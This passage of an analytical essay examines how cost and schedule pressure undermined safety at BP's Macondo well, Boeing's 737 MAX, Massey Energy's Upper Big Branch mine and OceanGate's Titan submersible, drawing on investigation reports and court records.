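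BP formally reviewed changes to a well's design, including the choice of the long string, but changes to procedures in the last days before a job did not normally go through that review. The National Commission found no sign that BP's engineers had formally analysed how the fragile rock, the small volume of cement, the missing centralizers and the other problems combined. Guide was accountable for both the rig's safety and its operations. BP was also reorganising, and many of the managers above the team had held their posts for only a few months.

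BP's investigators also described a chain of failures, under headings such as "Well Integrity Was Not Established or Failed". The National Commission went further and called management failure at all three companies the root cause. Five years later, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) included corporate governance and the indicators companies use to track safety among its key issues.

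The Commission proposed requiring companies to show that a cheaper or quicker option was as safe as the alternative, taking the rest of the well into account. If they had no time to do that, they should use only proven methods. Under this rule, BP would have had to justify removing the mud before setting the plug even if nobody on the rig had complained, whereas at Challenger nobody had to defend the launch until engineers objected.

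## How cost and training targets shaped safety decisions on the 737 MAX

Boeing executives set the most important commercial limits on the 737 MAX in 2011, more than five years before the FAA approved the aircraft, whereas BP's team made most of its trade-offs in the last two weeks of the job. Engineers who later wanted to change the 737 MAX's design had to argue against promises that Boeing had already made to its customers.

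### Bigger engines on a 1960s design

The 737 dates from a time when many passengers boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand, so it sits close to the ground. On the version before the MAX, the engines cleared the runway by 17 inches. In January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, and that a completely new aircraft was probably the right answer. That spring, according to press reports cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the chief executive of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to warn that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August, Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737. One industry analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

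The new engines were too large for the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. In the new position, their thrust tended to push the nose up even further when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In a steep high-speed turn that the FAA requires manufacturers to test, the change also made the control column slacken when it should have resisted smoothly. Engineers tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so they turned to software.

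The aircraft had two sensors on the sides of its nose that measured the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one at a time. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A single false reading could therefore activate it in normal flight, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected for it. They could stop it with two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, if they realised what was happening.

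Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016, Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a version that could move the stabilizer further at low speed to meet the FAA's rules on stalls. The change made a false activation more dangerous soon after take-off, when an aircraft is low and slow. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Teal told the committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He had trusted the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

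### A million dollars per aircraft

Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX with little retraining. The FAA has five levels of training for pilots moving between versions of an aircraft, from A to E. Boeing was aiming for Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer without a flight simulator. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that would cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have cost it roughly 7% to 8% of its profit on Southwest's aircraft.

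Teal described Level B training as a "design objective". Any new feature that pilots would have to learn about could threaten this objective, and by May 2013 Boeing had identified MCAS as one such risk. In July 2014, Boeing announced publicly that 737 pilots would not need a simulator course, although the FAA was still questioning this. The agency provisionally agreed to a computer course of about two hours in August 2016. In March 2017, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, wrote of a simulator requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen". That summer he talked an airline out of giving its pilots simulator training.

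Boeing's 2013 plan to present MCAS as part of the speed trim system came from the same concern. The company's tracking database included a complaint that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change. Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to regulators and airlines and had called it new. This fairly answers the charge that Boeing hid the system altogether, but regulators also needed to know what MCAS could do. A panel of international experts commissioned by the FAA found that the agency's specialists could not have learned from Boeing's certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The panel thought that specialists with this information would probably have demanded a formal review, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower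 the pilots' controls.

On the day that Leverkuhn and Teal approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove the system from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The schedule added to the pressure. Leverkuhn's team kept a countdown clock in its conference room, which he called an "excitement generator", and reminded staff of "the value of a day". In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from its planned retesting of the aircraft's electronics to save money. Every large project has deadlines and budgets, so these details matter less than the Southwest contract, which put a price on one safety decision before anyone knew what pilots would need to learn.

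### What happened to the warnings

In November 2012, Boeing's designers considered adding a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed, but Boeing used the existing warning light for speed trim failures instead. The rejected light would probably have helped less than it sounds, because it was for cases where MCAS failed to activate, and in both crashes MCAS activated when it should not have. But pilots would at least have learned from it that the system existed. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, testified that pilots needed a display showing each time MCAS engaged and what it was doing to the aircraft.

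In 2013, an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a system already used on Boeing's 787 that computes the aircraft's speed so that pilots can compare it with the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because the FAA might have required simulator training for it. This is the clearest example of the training target ruling out a safety feature, although nobody can be sure that the system would have prevented either crash. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from the requirement for a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several simultaneous warnings to deal with first, by arguing that fitting one would be impractical and too expensive. The Lion Air pilots later faced a confusing mass of warnings while fighting MCAS.

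In a November 2012 simulator test, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic", because by then the aircraft was going too fast to bring under control. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required them to.

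Boeing's documents refer to a "slow reaction time scenario", so it is not entirely clear whether MCAS surprised the pilot or the pilot was deliberately responding late. Either way, Boeing knew before it made MCAS more powerful that a slow response could be fatal. Its safety argument depended on pilots recognising the problem quickly, but its training target gave it a reason not to teach them about MCAS.

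In December 2015, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor. The 2016 concerns about repeated activation and false readings followed a June test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, or adjust the stabilizer for steady flight. Boeing's own test pilots were the main people who discounted these concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer badly out of position. This is very close to what happened in both crashes. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", without establishing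 whether the aircraft was dangerous.

With two sensors, Boeing could at least warn pilots when one was wrong, and the MAX's approved design included an alert for when the two disagreed. But the software tied the alert to an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing missed the fault in a test in July 2015 and found it in August 2017, a few months after the MAX entered service. An employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned to introduce another version of the aircraft. Boeing prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work, and the manual it gave Lion Air described the alert as if it worked.

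The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, and it would not have stopped MCAS. Still, Boeing's failure to tell the airlines about the broken alert is harder to excuse than its decisions about MCAS, where engineers disagreed about the danger. Nobody at Boeing disputed the fault, and telling the airlines would have cost very little.

The last warning came from the factory in June 2018, when Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 plant in Renton, Washington, emailed the 737's general manager, Scott Campbell, that schedule pressure was harming quality and that "all my internal warning bells are going off". They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would temporarily halt production if it had safety problems like these, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." The committee's account gives only Pierson's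 side of this conversation. Boeing kept increasing production. Pierson's warning was also about workmanship at the factory. Stopping the line might have been right, but it would not have kept the failed sensor off the Lion Air aircraft, because that sensor was a refurbished part that a mechanic fitted the day before the crash.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work for more than 50 years, because they know their products better than outsiders do and the agency has too few engineers to check everything itself. US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, which seemed to justify the arrangement. Previously, these employees dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005, the FAA introduced a system that let Boeing appoint them itself, and Boeing's managers filtered their communication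 with the agency. This reduced the number of questions FAA specialists had to answer, but made it harder for someone with a vague worry to mention it to them.

About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, while the FAA office overseeing them had roughly two dozen engineers. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. These included the review of MCAS safety documents that the FAA had originally planned to handle itself.

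In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Leverkuhn and Teal both knew about the survey but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant problem. The percentages don't measure how often pressure changed a decision, and employees with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Even so, 39% is high for people whose work depends on independence from their employer.

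The committee describes four issues that these employees knew about and did not report to the FAA: the plan to call MCAS part of speed trim, its repeated activation, the 10-second test and the broken alert. It acknowledges that not reporting them did not always break the rules. In three of the four cases, the employee had apparently not objected inside Boeing either, so letting employees report directly to the FAA might not have been enough without requiring them to do so.

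The FAA's test pilots knew about the more powerful version of MCAS because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the FAA offices responsible for pilot training and for overseeing Boeing. Those offices learned about it only after the Lion Air crash.

### When FAA managers overruled their own specialists

FAA specialists did know about other problems and objected to them. One was that fragments from a broken engine could cut the cable that controls the MAX's rudder. In 1989, engine fragments had cut a DC-10 airliner's hydraulic lines, and 112 people died. In 1997, the FAA told Boeing that fitting new engines to the 737 would mean reviewing this danger again. When Boeing fitted them, FAA managers offered it a way to comply without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to agree. An expert panel supported them in January 2017, but the manager with the final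 decision concluded that the certification had followed all the rules. The committee counted at least 18 FAA officials, including four managers, who had recommended otherwise.

In 2018, Boeing decided to stop putting copper foil on part of the 787's wings. The foil helped prevent lightning from igniting the fuel inside. Boeing built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA had approved the change. The agency's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019, Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. One FAA official told the committee's staff that Boeing was gaming the system, because a refusal would now force the company to scrap finished wings at a cost of millions of dollars.

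Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with this. He said Boeing was taking a financial risk, because manufacturers can build what they want but cannot deliver it without approval. That defence holds only if FAA managers are willing to refuse approval and make the company bear the loss.

Neither of these decisions contributed to the MAX crashes. The committee was also looking for such cases, and it does not say how often managers backed their specialists against Boeing. It calls such formal disagreements relatively infrequent. A draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in early 2020 suggests a wider problem, since 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the safety organisation's staff took part.

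### Why the MAX kept flying after the first crash

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018. Just over a week later, Boeing and the FAA each issued advice to pilots, but neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it. In January 2019, the company still maintained that MCAS did "not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety" and recommended Level A training, which only required pilots to read printed material.

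In December, the FAA had estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It is unclear which officials made that choice. A year later, Bahrami told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he was unfamiliar with the details of the estimate. He also could not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the crashes, although emails show that in January he had agreed to a call about Lion Air. In the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), its chair, Peter DeFazio, said that Boeing and the FAA both "gambled with public safety".

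The estimate of 15 crashes covers decades of flying by thousands of aircraft, so it implies a low risk over any few months. If 3,600 aircraft, about the number on order when the FAA certified the MAX, each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 7,200 years of service by a single aircraft. If 300 were flying that winter, the chance of a crash in the three months after the estimate was about 1%. The MAX's actual record was much worse, at roughly one crash per 200 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance was about 30%.

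American and Southwest were later reportedly losing $50,000 to $67,000 a day on each grounded MAX, so grounding 300 aircraft for three months would have cost roughly $1.5 billion. Assuming a second crash would cost $20 billion in lives and money, grounding was worthwhile if the chance of a crash was above 7.5%.

| Basis for the estimate | Chance of a crash within three months | Expected loss from flying on | Better choice |
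|---|---|---|---|
| The FAA's forecast | 1% | $200 million | Keep flying |
| The MAX's record so far | 30% | $6 billion | Ground the fleet |

These figures are very rough. One crash is a tiny sample, and pilots were better informed after November, so 30% was probably too high. But the FAA had reasons to distrust the lower figure. It knew Boeing had left the disagreement alert broken for more than a year without telling anyone. In December it learned that Boeing had not tested in a simulator how a combination of failures would affect pilots, and had not repeated its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful.

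The FAA repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify grounding the MAX. Like the managers on the Challenger teleconference, it wanted proof of danger before it would stop a flight. It also had less drastic options than grounding, such as naming MCAS in its directive to pilots or requiring simulator training on it. On 1 March 2019, it warned Boeing that Level A training might not be enough. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed nine days later. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

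### Pilots, mechanics and engineers

Some accounts put more of the blame on the airlines. The European Union banned Lion Air from its airports from 2007 to 2016. The mechanic who fitted the faulty sensor gave investigators photographs of the work, but they turned out to show a different aircraft. On the plane's last flight before the crash, the crew had the same trouble with MCAS, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them to use the cutout switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next crew had to work out the problem for themselves while MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

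Better maintenance or a fuller log entry might have saved flight 610, but not the Ethiopian aircraft, which had no known technical fault before its sensor failed after take-off. The Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator, but the captains of both flights had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The safe landing in Indonesia shows that pilots could overcome MCAS, but that crew needed an extra person in the cockpit to recognise what was happening. The landing is therefore weak evidence that two busy pilots would recognise it in four seconds, as had been assumed.

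Boeing's engineers share the blame with its managers because they broke the company's own requirement that MCAS should "not interfere with dive recovery". An internal FAA review, still in draft when the second aircraft crashed, nevertheless found that Boeing had complied with the agency's regulations.

The committee's majority staff also chose which emails to quote from an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The quotations are good evidence of what particular people thought, but not of how common those views were. Boeing's records explicitly link the training target to the rejection of synthetic airspeed and the plan to play down MCAS. The evidence linking the target to MCAS's reliance on a single sensor is weaker, because the people who dismissed concerns about the sensor seem to have believed that pilots would cope. After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and to stop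 activating repeatedly. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training for MAX pilots.

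## How Massey Energy put pressure on miners to keep producing coal

Anyone running a coal mine in 2010 must have known that methane and coal dust explode, whereas Boeing's staff disagreed about how dangerous MCAS was. United States (2016), the memorandum in which federal prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence for Blankenship, opens with a list of American mine disasters going back to 1900. Investigators traced several of the later ones to poor ventilation, uncontrolled coal dust or inadequate safety examinations. The last on the list, a fire that killed two miners in 2006, happened at another Massey mine, and the subsidiary involved pleaded guilty to wilful safety violations.

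### How a small fire became a large explosion

The disaster began at the longwall, the most productive part of Upper Big Branch, where a machine called a shearer ran along a track and cut coal with rotating drums. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) reconstructed the events of 5 April 2010 from physical evidence, company records and interviews with 269 people.

Methane had probably seeped through cracks in the floor near the tailgate, the end of the longwall where the air flowed out. The air should have carried the gas away, but Massey had put up only one of the two rows of extra roof supports its plan required. Part of the roof had fallen and restricted the airflow. The shearer was cutting sandstone as well as coal, and two of its bits had worn flat. Worn bits rubbing against rock can leave streaks of metal hot enough to ignite methane. Water sprays normally cool the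 streaks and push gas away from the shearer's drums, but seven nozzles were missing.

The gas caught fire, someone stopped the shearer just before 3 p.m., and the miners nearby started to leave. About two minutes after the fire began, it reached a larger pocket of methane and caused a small explosion. That explosion ignited the coal dust that Massey had allowed to build up. Mines are supposed to spread rock dust, a powder that doesn't burn, so that coal dust cannot carry a flame. MSHA found no evidence that Massey had ever spread any in the tailgate's airway while mining the longwall. The dust explosion killed miners as far as 5,000 feet from the first flame.

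MSHA concluded that nobody would have died if basic precautions had prevented the fire, the methane explosion or the dust explosion. Cutting bits, nozzles and rock dust are cheap, but fitting the bits and nozzles and spreading the dust takes people and time away from producing coal. At full output the longwall could produce more than $600,000 worth of coal a day, according to the *Indictment* of Blankenship (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, 2014). The indictment contains allegations, but it drew heavily on Massey's own records. Between 1 March and 5 April 2010, the mine's examiners recorded about 937 hazards (roughly 26 a day) involving coal, coal dust or too little rock dust, and Massey did not properly correct most of them.

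### Was it a sudden rush of gas?

Blankenship blamed a sudden inundation of natural gas. The *Blankenship Appeal Brief* (2016) adds that MSHA had made things worse by insisting on a ventilation plan that reduced airflow where miners were working.

MSHA tested the gas theory and rejected it. The flame's path and the explosion's pressures did not fit a huge release of gas, and only a limited amount of methane was detected before and after. Gas had burst into the mine in 2003 and 2004, but it came through small cracks, stayed near them and dispersed within a few days. Investigators also found no evidence that the miners had cut into a gas well.

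MSHA was not a neutral judge of a theory under which it was partly to blame. But *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), the report of a separate inquiry commissioned by West Virginia's governor, also blamed poor ventilation, too little rock dust and badly maintained sprays. Davitt McAteer had once run MSHA, but the inquiry criticised the agency for failing to use all its powers against Massey. Some uncertainty remains, because the explosion destroyed evidence and 18 company officials, including Blankenship, refused to answer questions.

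Rock dust limits how far an explosion can spread, whatever started it, so even a sudden rush of gas would not excuse its absence. The methane explosion in 1997 and the bursts in 2003 and 2004 also gave Massey good reason to expect more gas.

### Production reports every half hour

The half-hourly reports Blankenship received covered the longwall's output and the reasons for any delay, according to the indictment. They came to his home by fax on evenings and weekends. He also received reports on the other sections every two hours and approved or rejected every proposed hire. When Chris Blanchard, who ran the subsidiary that operated the mine, asked to spend $750 for a contractor to check equipment for the winter, Blankenship wrote back, "Nonsense Giving Money Away".

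*United States of America v. Donald L. Blankenship* (Wynn, 2017), the appeal court opinion upholding Blankenship's conviction, summarises the trial evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution. It does not mention the half-hourly reports, but it describes close supervision of the mine's operations and staffing, and daily reports to Blankenship on safety citations. Inspectors identified 549 violations at Upper Big Branch in 2009. Massey's chief executive was therefore regularly told about safety problems, unlike the officials who could have stopped the Challenger launch, who never heard about the engineers' objection.

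Blankenship's notes to managers were mostly about producing more coal at lower cost. Blanchard testified under immunity that Blankenship never told him in the notes to break safety rules, and Blankenship's lawyers offered an innocent explanation for each of the notes that prosecutors relied on most.

| Date | What Blankenship wrote | The defence's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Mine superintendents should "run coal" and not "build overcasts" (structures that help direct air through the mine) | A second memo a few days later put safety first |
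| February 2008 | "We'll worry about ventilation or other issues at an appropriate time." | Engineers' long-term ventilation planning could wait |
| March 2008 | "Do not cut any overcasts." | Miners could blast the rock instead of cutting it, which was easier on the equipment |
| April 2008 | "Run coal. Don't bolt for the year 2525." | This was not an order to break the rules on roof bolts |

Some of these explanations are plausible, but the second memo from 2005 is less reassuring than it sounds. It urged superintendents to do construction work without taking people and equipment from the sections that "pay the bills", so a superintendent with nobody to spare could comply only by postponing the work.

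In one example from the indictment, miners in August 2009 were a week or two from finishing a drainage path around the longwall when a Massey executive told them to abandon it so that the longwall could start sooner. In November, water filled at least two airways from floor to roof. In December, an inspector found miners working in water up to four feet deep and ordered a shutdown, so skipping the drainage hurt production as well as safety.

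Another section stood idle that month because its return airway, which carries contaminated air out of the mine, was flooded. When Blanchard resisted reopening the section, Blankenship accused him of letting MSHA run his mines. Blanchard later agreed that this was not an instruction to break the rules. According to the *Blankenship Appeal Brief*, the mine eventually did more than MSHA required.

### What became of Bill Ross's warnings

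Bill Ross had worked at MSHA for more than three decades, most recently supervising ventilation in one of its districts, when Massey hired him in 2008 to help it reduce violations. He trained foremen across the company, and in June 2009 he told a company lawyer and a board member what he had learned. The lawyer wrote a memo, which went to Blankenship. *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which Wall, Wood and colleagues submitted to the Supreme Court for the government in 2017, quotes the memo's description of the attitude at many Massey mines: "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines". West Virginia Public Broadcasting reported from the trial that foremen had complained to Ross of working with "skeleton crews", and that he thought Massey's biggest problem was a shortage of workers.

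The fines were small compared with the value of the coal, so on their own they gave managers little financial reason to stop production. In the first half of 2009, the group of mines that included Upper Big Branch received about 596 citations, with estimated fines of $918,401, or roughly $1,500 each. Stopping the longwall for an hour at full output would have delayed about $25,000 worth of coal, equal to about 16 average fines. The comparison is rough, because Massey could still mine the coal later and inspectors could close parts of the mine.

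Blankenship responded to the memo by asking Ross to propose solutions, and met him for lunch that summer. Ross suggested adding one worker to each of Massey's roughly 50 mine sections, and Blankenship asked what that would cost. Ross did not know, but replied that "you cannot afford a disaster", according to the Observer-Reporter's *Witness*. If each worker cost $100,000 a year, the total would have been $5 million a year, or $15 million if each section needed one on each of three shifts. Prosecutors said Massey had more than $600 million in cash and cash equivalents that June.

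Ross testified that Massey never took his advice to hire more miners. He had expected the company to share his recommendations widely, but someone marked them confidential, according to Marra's *Ross Safety Recommendations Kept Confidential at Massey*. Blankenship recorded himself saying that if Massey had a fatal accident, the original memo would be a terrible document "to be in discovery", meaning among the evidence a company must hand over in a lawsuit.

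In August 2009, Massey started a Hazard Elimination Program. Massey's chief operating officer had proposed cutting violations by 20%, and Blankenship raised the target to 50%. Prosecution witnesses Ross and Blanchard testified that Blankenship wanted fewer violations. Under cross-examination, Ross admitted that he had not known the staffing at Upper Big Branch, and Blanchard accepted that the mine might have had as many miners as its competitors. The defence could therefore fairly argue that Blankenship cared about the number of citations and doubted that hiring more miners would reduce it.

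But Massey did not give the mine the time and staff it needed to meet the new target. In January 2010 Ross wrote to a company lawyer, "I fear the worst is yet to come". Within weeks Massey was cutting staff at Upper Big Branch. Managers who have to reduce citations without slowing production also have a reason to hide violations.

### Hiding violations from inspectors

Massey hid safety violations from inspectors at its Upper Big Branch mine. When inspectors drove past the guardhouse, a guard radioed the mine office, which telephoned the crews underground, often in code. The most distant crews could get up to two hours' warning, according to the indictment. Bobbie Pauley, a former miner and dispatcher there, testified that after a warning, miners would "make sure you were running legal" (Insurance Journal, 2015). They turned on neglected ventilation systems and spread rock dust, jobs they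 otherwise skipped because managers worried about slowing production.

Pauley conceded that Blankenship had never personally ordered her to give warnings, according to Claims Journal's *Massey Warning System Kept Miners a Step Ahead of Inspectors* (2015). Prosecutors argued at sentencing that he had encouraged the warnings at least once, but the jury had not convicted him of obstructing inspectors. Miners also got warnings when top executives were coming underground, so those executives may have seen a safer mine than usual.

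The warnings show that the miners knew what the law required and could meet some of those requirements within two hours. They also mean that the official count of violations was almost certainly too low.

By keeping two sets of books, Massey hid hazards that inspectors might have missed even on a surprise visit. The internal set, which inspectors and ordinary miners couldn't see, mentioned the practice of removing water sprays from the shearer. Miners told MSHA that managers pressed them not to record hazards in the official book. MSHA's audit also found that the mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as Massey reported.

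### Four years without a complaint

Miners who stopped work to fix a hazard could lose their jobs. When one foreman halted production because of ventilation problems, someone overheard Blanchard threaten to "bring the whole crew outside and get rid of every one of you". A senior company official suspended another foreman for delaying production by an hour or two to make safety corrections. Both accounts come from MSHA's interviews. The law protected miners from retaliation for reporting hazards, but a miner with a family to support might not have wanted to rely on that protection.

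For about four years before the explosion, MSHA received no complaints about underground conditions at Upper Big Branch, although miners could call its toll-free line anonymously. Massey had its own line for safety complaints, but miners said they were reluctant to use it because they feared retaliation. In a small crew, a foreman may be able to guess who made an anonymous call.

Miners' silence is good evidence that a mine is safe only if they would speak up about danger. Suppose a mine is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If its miners feel free to complain, the chance of four years without a complaint might be 10% at a dangerous mine and 80% at a safe one. Four years of silence would then cut the chance that the mine is dangerous from 50% to about 11%. If the miners are afraid to complain, those chances might be 95% and 98%, and the same silence would lower the chance of danger only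 to about 49%.

Fear may not fully explain why miners did not complain more. Massey trained them badly, especially in recognising hazards, so some may not have realised how much danger they were in. Others may have thought complaining was pointless when inspectors were already writing hundreds of citations. MSHA also collected most of its evidence of intimidation after 29 people had died, when survivors had reason to judge managers' behaviour more harshly.

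But the foremen who told Ross about skeleton crews were willing to talk to someone from outside their own mine who was trying to help them. Regulators could also have compared the lack of complaints with their own inspection records. In the 15 months before the explosion, only two other underground coal mines in the country had received a greater number of serious citations. When inspectors find that many problems at a mine and nobody who works there reports any, regulators have reason to ask whether people are afraid to speak up.

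## What happened when OceanGate's chief executive had the final say on safety

Several people at OceanGate told the chief executive, Stockton Rush, directly that his submersible was unsafe, whereas many of Massey's miners had been too afraid to speak up. Rush was also the company's chief pilot and main investor, and he could overrule everyone who objected. All three of the company's directors of engineering told the US Coast Guard that Rush made the engineering decisions himself. The first, Tony Nissen, said his job was "more about rounding up the cattle".

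### A hull with an unknown lifespan

Submersibles that dive this deep usually have a spherical steel or titanium hull that typically holds up to three people. Rush wanted room for five, so Titan's hull was a cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. The cylinder's wall was about five inches of carbon fibre set in epoxy resin, and workers glued it to titanium rings that held the domes. Carbon fibre is light, so a smaller and cheaper ship could support the dives.

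Carbon fibre works well in aircraft, where air pressure inside the cabin stretches it. Deep water squeezes it instead, and engineers know much less about how it behaves under compression. Metals used in submersibles bend before they fail, but carbon fibres snap with little visible warning, and every broken fibre permanently weakens the hull. Engineers therefore need to know how many dives a carbon-fibre hull can survive.

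OceanGate had some evidence that the hull could survive one dive. In early 2021 it tested Titan's second hull for four days in a pressure chamber, at pressures equivalent to depths of up to 4,200 metres. The Titanic lies at about 3,800 metres. An engineering firm, Collier Aerospace, calculated safety factors of at least 4.6 for the strength of the carbon fibre. But those calculations assumed sound material, with properties that OceanGate had supplied and never tested. The real hull had voids in the glue between its layers, and wrinkles that workers ground flat. Two one-third-scale models had imploded early, one at the pressure found about 3,000 metres down. OceanGate then changed how it cured the carbon fibre to reduce wrinkling, but did not pressure-test a model made in the new way.

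OceanGate had almost no evidence about how many dives the hull could survive. When Collier asked about this, the company replied that its monitoring system would detect any growing damage. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible implosion and loss of life* (2026) concluded that OceanGate did not know how long the hull would last under repeated dives to the Titanic.

Before its final dive, the second hull had reached that depth 13 times. If each dive had carried a 10% chance of disaster, the hull would still have had about a 25% chance of surviving all 13. That calculation assumes a constant risk, but damage that builds up makes each dive more dangerous than the last.

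### Listening for the hull to crack

The monitoring system had eight acoustic sensors to pick up the sound of breaking fibres, and 16 strain gauges to measure how the hull deformed. A bar on the pilot's screen turned yellow when a sensor had counted 30 loud bursts, and red above 50. Rush chose these limits, and none of the employees the US Coast Guard interviewed could explain how he had arrived at them. His engineers also wanted an audible alarm, but he refused.

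Monitoring the hull was a reasonable idea. In June 2018 an acoustics consultant wrote that the monitoring system should detect an impending failure early enough to prevent a catastrophe. An engineer at the University of Washington, which had worked with OceanGate, thought the data could show between dives whether the hull needed inspection or retirement, but he did not think the system could predict a failure during a dive. OceanGate never tested a full-size hull to failure, so it could not know how much warning the pilot would get. A Boeing engineer testified that if the hull buckled, the sensors might give no warning at all.

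Even a working alarm would have had to sound very early to be useful. Titan descended at about 33 metres a minute. If it could rise at the same speed, the pressure on the hull would have fallen by less than a tenth in the ten minutes after an alarm near the Titanic.

On 18 June 2023, Titan's crew sent a routine message that they had dropped two weights. They sent no distress message before the vessel imploded seconds later. Investigators could not recover the monitoring data from the wreck, so nobody knows what Rush saw on the screen.

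### The people who objected to the first hull

David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, listed 26 items that needed attention in his January 2018 inspection of Titan's first hull. He wanted more tests before anyone took it deep, and he argued with Rush and other managers for two hours. Rush recorded the meeting, and the transcript is among the exhibits on the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page. OceanGate wrote in its dismissal letter that the two men were at "an impasse" over the hull and that firing Lochridge was "the only option". OceanGate did send the hull to 4,000 metres without a crew that June, before Rush took it almost as deep by himself in December, but the Coast Guard found that the company took no action in response to Lochridge's report.

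Lochridge then complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that protects whistleblowers. OceanGate sued him. The agency's investigator had a backlog and never started on the case. He emailed the Coast Guard to alert it, but the email did not arrive. Lochridge withdrew his complaint in December 2018 because of the strain on him and his wife. The Coast Guard later called this a missed opportunity for the government to intervene early, and admitted that its poor coordination with the agency was partly responsible.

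After a conference in February 2018, more than 20 people in the submersible industry, none of whom had authority over Rush, signed a letter urging him to follow established safety practices. The Marine Technology Society's rules kept it from sending the letter officially, but Rush received a copy and telephoned the letter's organiser.

In April 2019 the owner of another submersible joined a dive to 3,760 metres and heard noises like gunshots. He wrote to Rush that the noises seemed to come from a defect in one part of the hull, and later asked what criteria OceanGate had for deciding whether to dive again. In the reply quoted by the Coast Guard, Rush gave no criteria but said he was planning up to five more dives, partly to collect more acoustic data.

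That spring Rush asked Nissen to approve the summer's Titanic expedition. Nissen refused because the hull was flexing too much and was an untested prototype. Rush then scheduled more test dives. No other objection to the first hull had as clear an effect on what he did. On 29 May, while checking Titan before a dive, a pilot shone a light behind the plastic insert that lined the hull and found a crack. It ran about four feet along the hull and a third of the way around it. OceanGate might have found the crack before the expedition anyway, but Nissen's refusal had given the company more time.

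In July OceanGate fired Nissen. By his account, Rush said that two board members blamed Nissen for not realising that the hull was compromised, and that either Nissen or Rush would have to go. Nissen had refused to approve this hull for dives to the Titanic, and by his account Rush had made most of the engineering decisions, though a company can reasonably dismiss an engineering director whose hull cracks. OceanGate truthfully told customers that it had cancelled the expedition because its support ship had withdrawn, but did not mention the crack. Rush publicly acknowledged signs of fatigue in the hull the following January.

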